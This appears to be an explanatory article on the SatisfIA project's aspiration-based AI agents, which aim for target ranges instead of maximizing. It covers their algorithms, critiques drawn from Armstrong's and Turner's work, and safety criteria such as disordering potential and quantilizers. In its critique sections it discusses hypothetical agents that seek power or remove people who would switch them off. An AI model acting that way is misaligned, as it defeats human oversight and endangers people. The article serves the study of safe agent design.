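Hitting an exact average still requires precise behavior, and few users need that precision. The project's second algorithm therefore accepts a range, such as 21 apples give or take two. The agent assigns each action the range closest to the current one that fits inside the action's feasibility interval and is no wider than the current range. It uses the midpoints of these ranges to pick and mix two actions, and afterwards rescales both ends of the range.

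Suppose the household in the shopping example accepts anything from 2 to 3 apples on average. The agent assigns walking a range of 3 to 4 apples, with a midpoint of 3.5, and assigns staying at home 0. To reach the household's midpoint of 2.5, the agent walks with probability 2.5 ÷ 3.5 = 5/7. The expected number of apples is then between 2.14 and 2.86, depending on what the agent does at the market, which is within the household's range. The expected number could have fallen outside that range if the agent had allowed walking a much wider range than the household's.

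### Several metrics at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. The team sketched an extension to several metrics in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, and Dima and colleagues worked it out in their paper, which they corrected slightly in February 2025. In their example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The acceptable combinations form a target set, which must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. The agent needs this because it chooses between actions at random, so its expected results are averages.

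Like Selten's decision maker, the agent never combines the quantities into a single score. The user decides in advance which combinations are acceptable, so the agent needs no urgency order or retreat variable.

With two metrics, the expected Totals that the agent can reach form a polygon instead of an interval, and the shape gets harder to handle as metrics are added. Dima and colleagues replace it with a simplex, a shape with one more corner than there are metrics, such as a triangle for two metrics or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner stands for the expected Totals of one reference policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions throughout the task. The agent could reach any point inside the simplex by choosing among these policies at random.

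At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and one more for each corner, to pull the average toward that corner if necessary. It shifts the target set into each candidate's own simplex and shrinks the set if it does not fit. Then it computes probabilities that make the freely chosen action as likely as possible while keeping the average inside the current target set. With a single metric, the agent in effect mixes the free choice with at most one action that counteracts it.

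An agent that starts as a satisficer may not remain one under this method. Suppose the bus is the only way to the market, so the household can expect at most 4 apples, and it asks for at least 2.5. The agent's range at home is 2.5 to 4, which makes it a satisficer because the range reaches the maximum. When the bus arrives, the agent shifts the range into the market's interval of 3 to 6 without stretching it, so the new range is 4.125 to 5.625. The top is now below the maximum of 6, so the agent can no longer buy two packs for certain, as a satisficer could.

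Dima and colleagues proved that the time needed for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and polynomially with the number of metrics. When the target set is itself a simplex, their upper bound grows with the fourth power of the number of metrics. Before the first action, the agent must also search for suitable reference policies. Dima and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the number of rounds in this search grows in proportion to the number of metrics. In 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight, the average number of rounds stayed below twice the number of metrics plus one (17 rounds for eight metrics).

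Each round takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions in the model, which can be very large. The simulated tasks had only ten steps, with two actions per step and two possible results per action, but this gave about a million different endings. Twenty steps would give about a trillion. As one remedy, the project proposes splitting a large task into a hierarchy, in which an action such as buying six apples from a particular merchant becomes a smaller task with its own targets.

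## Whether pursuing a target makes an agent safer

An agent can hit its target on average and still do harm in the process. The SatisfIA project argues that an agent that doesn't maximize is safer because it has less reason to go to extremes and can choose among many plans, including harmless ones. Critics doubt both points, and some doubt that such an agent can exist.

### Fitting a utility function afterwards

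Their doubt rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, it chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. On this view, any capable agent that seems not to maximize is maximizing a function that nobody has written down.

Heitzig answers that such a function is trivial to construct. Take any program that gives one output for each input, and define a function that equals 1 for that output and 0 for every other. The program "maximizes" this function, but you have to know what the program does before you can write the function down. The project therefore defines a maximizer by how it works. In *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, from April 2024, an agent is a maximizer only if it starts with the function and searches for its maximum.

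SatisfIA's agents also break one of the theorem's conditions. In the shopping example, the agent may choose randomly between walking and staying at home, because neither action alone meets its target. An expected utility maximizer never needs to randomize, because the value of a random mixture is an average of the values of its parts, so at least one part is as good as the mixture. Critics can reply that someone could exploit an agent with such preferences through a carefully chosen series of trades. Heitzig responds that this works only if the agent acts on its preferences automatically, regardless of the trades it has already made.

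His distinction between searching for a maximum and fitting a function afterwards is sound, but the algorithm is closer to maximizing than the definition suggests. To find its feasibility intervals, the agent must compute the policy with the highest expected Total. It doesn't then carry out that policy, except that if the user in the shopping example asks for six apples, the agent does maximize.

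### Maximizing by another route

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has pointed out that a limited goal can still lead to unlimited effort. An agent that gets a fixed reward for having 100 stamps, and none otherwise, will maximize the probability that it has them. It could recount them forever or keep guarding against less and less likely thefts.

Heitzig's agents avoid this by aiming for an expected Total, or for a probability of success well below 100 percent. But an agent could meet an expected Total of 100 stamps with a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million. Dima and colleagues show how to state goals as probabilities instead, with a minimum for each desired event and a maximum for each undesired one. Their range for a desired event goes up to 100 percent, so an agent can still maximize that probability, as it can in the tea butler's task.

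An agent that can rewrite itself might also stop being a satisficer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued that a maximizer generally achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function. If a satisficer's own strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it can reach its threshold more easily by becoming a maximizer.

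Armstrong's post gives an example that it credits to a reader. Sally wants at least nine paperclips on average. A game show tosses a coin, and if she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer, she would take the nine and average only 8.5. If she first turned herself into a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and average exactly nine, which meets her target.

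Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she decides one step at a time. A SatisfIA agent would work backwards from the end and find that, depending on its choices, its expected total could be anywhere from 8.5 to 9 paperclips. With a target of 9, it would refuse the first offer, as a maximizer would, and would not need to rewrite itself. With a target of 8.75, it would accept the offer half the time.

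Armstrong later described an agent much like Heitzig's. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), the agent keeps its expected utility between two bounds. It has no direct reason to become a maximizer, because that could push the expectation above the upper bound. If nothing is uncertain, it could instead maximize a new function that equals 1 inside the range and 0 outside, which is a version of Miles's problem. Under uncertainty, the agent may follow a policy that no natural utility function would recommend. Suppose it sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the one it picks. Picking at random averages 1/2, and always taking the larger number averages 2/3. The agent could reach an average of 25/48 by taking the larger number when both exceed 1/2 and otherwise picking at random. (Armstrong gives 19/48, which is an arithmetical slip.)

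In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, also from 2017, Armstrong considers agents that maximize a function of expected utility instead of expected utility itself. An agent with a target range is one of these if the function is highest inside the range. He finds that such agents generally don't seem to turn themselves into ordinary maximizers.

An agent that pursues a target could still build or hire a maximizer. If this helper maximized the same quantity, it would overshoot the target, so an agent with an accurate model would avoid using it. But a helper that maximized something else, such as the probability of staying inside the target range, could meet the target exactly. The *Informal introduction* says in a footnote that a full rule would also have to forbid causing others to maximize, but leaves this outside the project's scope for now. This is a large omission for agents that can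 write software or direct other agents.

### Power and conflicting goals

Even an agent that never maximizes might seek power, because power helps with most goals. Alexander Turner's argument for this starts with an agent that can either take a cherry or keep a choice between a banana and an apple, and for which only its favourite fruit is good enough. The banana or the apple comes first in four of the six possible rankings of the fruits, so most rankings favour keeping the choice. An agent that has resources and stays switched on can bring about far more outcomes than one that people have shut down, so the majority of goals that favour power could be much larger.

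In a 2022 conference paper, Turner and Tadepalli extended this reasoning from optimal agents to many other kinds. The argument applies to agents that are retargetable, meaning that changing their goal changes what they do. Turner's results cover satisficers that choose at random among good enough plans, and agents that choose the plan whose expected utility is closest to a set value. He concluded that agents based on expected utility are dangerous because they are so easy to direct toward a wrong goal, not because they maximize too hard.

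Heitzig replies that the theorems apply to agents that choose by expected utility alone, whereas his agents would also use safety criteria. This is fair, but it means the criteria have to provide the safety. An agent that hit its target and otherwise chose at random would still be the kind of agent Turner describes.

The theorems count every way of reassigning values among outcomes, but people don't choose goals for machines at random, which Turner lists as a limitation. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that such theorems do not establish the kind of power-seeking that arguments for an existential catastrophe need. The theorems are stronger evidence that a target alone does not make an agent safe than that agents with targets will try to take control.

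Other critics say the danger comes from conflicting goals, not from maximizing. An agent whose goal is to make a few trillion paperclips, and no more, may still get rid of people who would switch it off. Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a severe problem, and describes his approach as potentially necessary for safety but not a complete plan. He wants AI systems to refuse tasks that conflict with other people's foreseeable goals, and suggests that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. He expects such a jury to reject nearly all maximizing goals, so someone has to work out how to pursue limited goals safely.

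The disagreement is partly about how much safer a target makes an agent. One critic granted that an agent told to make a billion paperclips would be less dangerous than one with no limit, because it might have better odds of succeeding by improving the paperclip business than by fighting humanity. But the limit would not help if the agent cared about gaining the last fraction of a percent of certainty that it would succeed.

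### Choosing among acceptable plans

A maximizer usually has one best policy, or a few that are nearly equivalent. Many more policies meet a target, and the project aims to make the agent choose a safe one. Its first two criteria for choosing were deliberately simple, and a small example showed how they fail.

An agent has a week to collect 14 apples, and each day it can harvest up to six or eat up to six. One criterion favours actions that leave the target near the middle of the range of totals the agent can still reach. If it harvests *a* apples on the first day, it can finish the week with anything from *a* − 36 to *a* + 36, and the middle of that range is *a*. This criterion therefore favours harvesting six apples on the first day, which brings the middle as close to 14 as possible. The other criterion favours a moderate harvest each day, and the middle of the daily range from −6 to 6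 is zero. An agent following this second criterion does nothing until it would otherwise miss the target.

| Criterion | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the target near the middle | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep each day's harvest near the middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Both criteria were supposed to prevent extreme actions, yet each makes the agent harvest the maximum on two days. When the team added the criteria together, the agent still started with six apples. It chooses the option with the lower score, and six apples score (14 − 6)² + 6² = 100 while five score 106.

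But this calculation leaves out the team's scaling of each criterion by its range of possible values. With the scaling, harvesting six apples on the first day scores (8/72)² + (6/12)², or about 0.26, and harvesting none scores (14/72)², or about 0.04. The agent then harvests 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 apples on the first five days, and 4 and 5, in either order, on the last two. The combination therefore avoids extremes in this example if the agent applies it as defined.

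The team thought the problem was that the criteria look only one step ahead, so it proposed measures that take later actions into account. The main one is disordering potential, which Dima and colleagues define as the greatest unpredictability, measured by Shannon entropy, that the agent could cause from a given state if it tried. If an agent has two possible actions on each of three days, and every sequence leads with certainty to a different future, there are eight futures and the disordering potential is log 8. If it has only one course of action left, with a certain result, the potential is 0. An agent that prefers states with low potential avoids positions where a malfunction could cause chaos.

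This measure counts possible futures without weighting them by how bad they are. An agent that can put a deck of cards in any order has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible futures, whereas a button that sets off one disaster adds only one. The problem comes from the project's preference for criteria that are "largely unrelated to concrete human values" (*Informal introduction*).

Another criterion favours staying close to a default policy, which the agent might learn by watching people do similar tasks. For each action the agent takes, its probability of taking that action is divided by the default policy's probability, and the penalty is the average logarithm of these ratios. If the default policy takes an action 1 percent of the time and the agent takes it half the time, the logarithm is log 50, or about 3.9. Unlike disordering potential, this criterion can draw on human judgment about which actions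 are sensible, but it also discourages useful actions that people rarely think of. Dima and colleagues derive formulas for both measures but do not test whether they make agents safer.

In the project's design, agents should not strictly minimize any of these measures, because a combined safety score could leave out something important, and an agent that minimized it would again be optimizing a mistaken function. Dima and colleagues suggest drawing actions at random, with probability proportional to exp(−β × score), where a higher score means a less safe action and β controls how strongly the score affects the choice. They also think randomness itself makes an agent safer, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

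Randomness is risky when some actions are disastrous. Suppose an agent has ten actions at every step, nine equally safe and one catastrophic, and β makes each safe action about 7.4 times as likely as the catastrophic one. The agent has a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe at each step, and more than a 75 percent chance over 100 steps. The team has also considered removing the worst actions before drawing one, which would prevent this if the catastrophic action scored among the worst.

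### Quantilizers

SatisfIA relies on randomness for safety, as do quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015. A quantilizer chooses at random among the top-ranked fraction of actions drawn from a base distribution, such as the things people usually do. If it uses the top tenth, no action can become more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution. So if people would cause a disaster once in a million attempts, the quantilizer would cause it at most once in 100,000. SatisfIA's basic algorithm has no such bound, because its choices aren't tied to a distribution known to be fairly safe.

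Heitzig has two objections to quantilizers. First, the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so ranking whole policies soon becomes impractical. His agents decide step by step instead. Second, harmful policies may not be rare enough among the highest-ranked ones. Turner adds that people would probably rerun a quantilizer until it did something interesting, so even the interesting plans in the base distribution would have to be safe.

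### When the agent has to learn

Planning with a correct model avoids a difficulty that Dumas and Heitzig ran into during the 2023 internship. They worked with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and with DQN, its neural-network version. They tested the agents on bandits (problems like choosing between slot machines), a boat race, and an empty grid with an exit.

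In the simplest version, the agent aimed at each step for a value a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest it could expect. In the bandit problem, the average result rose in proportion to this fraction. In the boat race it seemed to rise with the square of the fraction, and the grid results looked similar but noisier. A two-step task shows how a squared relationship can arise. Suppose an agent set to one half reaches a valuable room half the time, and once there collects half of the 20 points available. It averages 5 points instead of 10, so the user cannot choose a result just by choosing a fraction.

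Dumas and Heitzig therefore gave the agent an overall target and rescaled it after each step, as the later planning algorithm does. This was unstable. Subtracting what the agent had already received from the target gave steadier results, though this method can fail in principle. If the target is 10 points and the first step brings either 15 or 1 with equal probability, the agent can collect nine more after a 1 but may have no way to lose the extra five after a 15. In that case, it averages 12.5 instead of 10.

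Rescaling is hard to learn because the agent needs accurate values, whereas a maximizer only has to rank its options correctly. Suppose two actions are worth 20 and 10, but an agent early in training estimates them at 2 and 1. A maximizer still picks the better action. An agent with a target of 10 also picks that action, because both estimates are below the target, and gets twice what the user wanted. Agents in the bandit experiments made this kind of mistake early in training.

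In a later version, the agent learned separate lower and upper bounds on its values. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit problem and the boat race, the policies behind these bounds had settled, but the estimated values were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling worked as well as subtraction. This version performed poorly on the grid, possibly because the two policies gathered experience of different places, with one learning to linger in a corner while the other headed for the exit.

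An intern ran these experiments over two months as his first reinforcement learning project, so they are stronger evidence that the method is difficult than that it cannot work. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest learning is viable after all. They add that a learning agent that used criteria such as disordering potential would also have to learn the probabilities of the next states.

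### Hard-coded rules and trained networks

Other AI methods already use targets. A decision transformer is a neural network that produces actions meant to achieve a return the user specifies, and the *Informal introduction* calls it the closest existing design. Agents based on active inference try to bring about a particular probability distribution of observations. Dima and colleagues place their approach between the two, because a decision transformer's goal is a single number and an active inference agent's goal can be any distribution.

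A decision transformer nevertheless conflicts with one of the project's working hypotheses. The *Informal introduction* holds that people must write the agent's decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from its model of the world, so that they can verify how it chooses. This rules out a single large neural network that learns its own policy, yet today's leading agents rely on large networks that learn much of their decision-making in training. Developers could use such a network only to predict the results of actions and leave the choice to a hand-written planner, but the planner's guarantee would then depend on the network's probabilities being right. Giving a trained agent a target in its instructions would not provide that guarantee, because the network could pursue the target in any way it had learned.

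Heitzig has long held that avoiding maximization is not enough for safety and that no agent, human or artificial, should acquire too much power. In 2025 he turned to agents that softly maximize a measure of human power, roughly people's ability to pursue a wide range of goals. "Softly" means the agent favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the best one.

The new approach is hard to reconcile with the project's 2024 rule, which forbids an agent to aim at maximizing any function of the state or history of the world. The rule allows exceptions for functions of the agent's own policy, such as its randomness, but human power is a fact about the world. The new approach keeps the randomness but gives up the target, since it always counts more human power as better. It addresses the objection about conflicting goals more directly than a target for apples could, because an agent that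 disempowered people would lower its own score. But a measure of power can also be incomplete, so Heitzig's original worry about maximization still applies, though less strongly.
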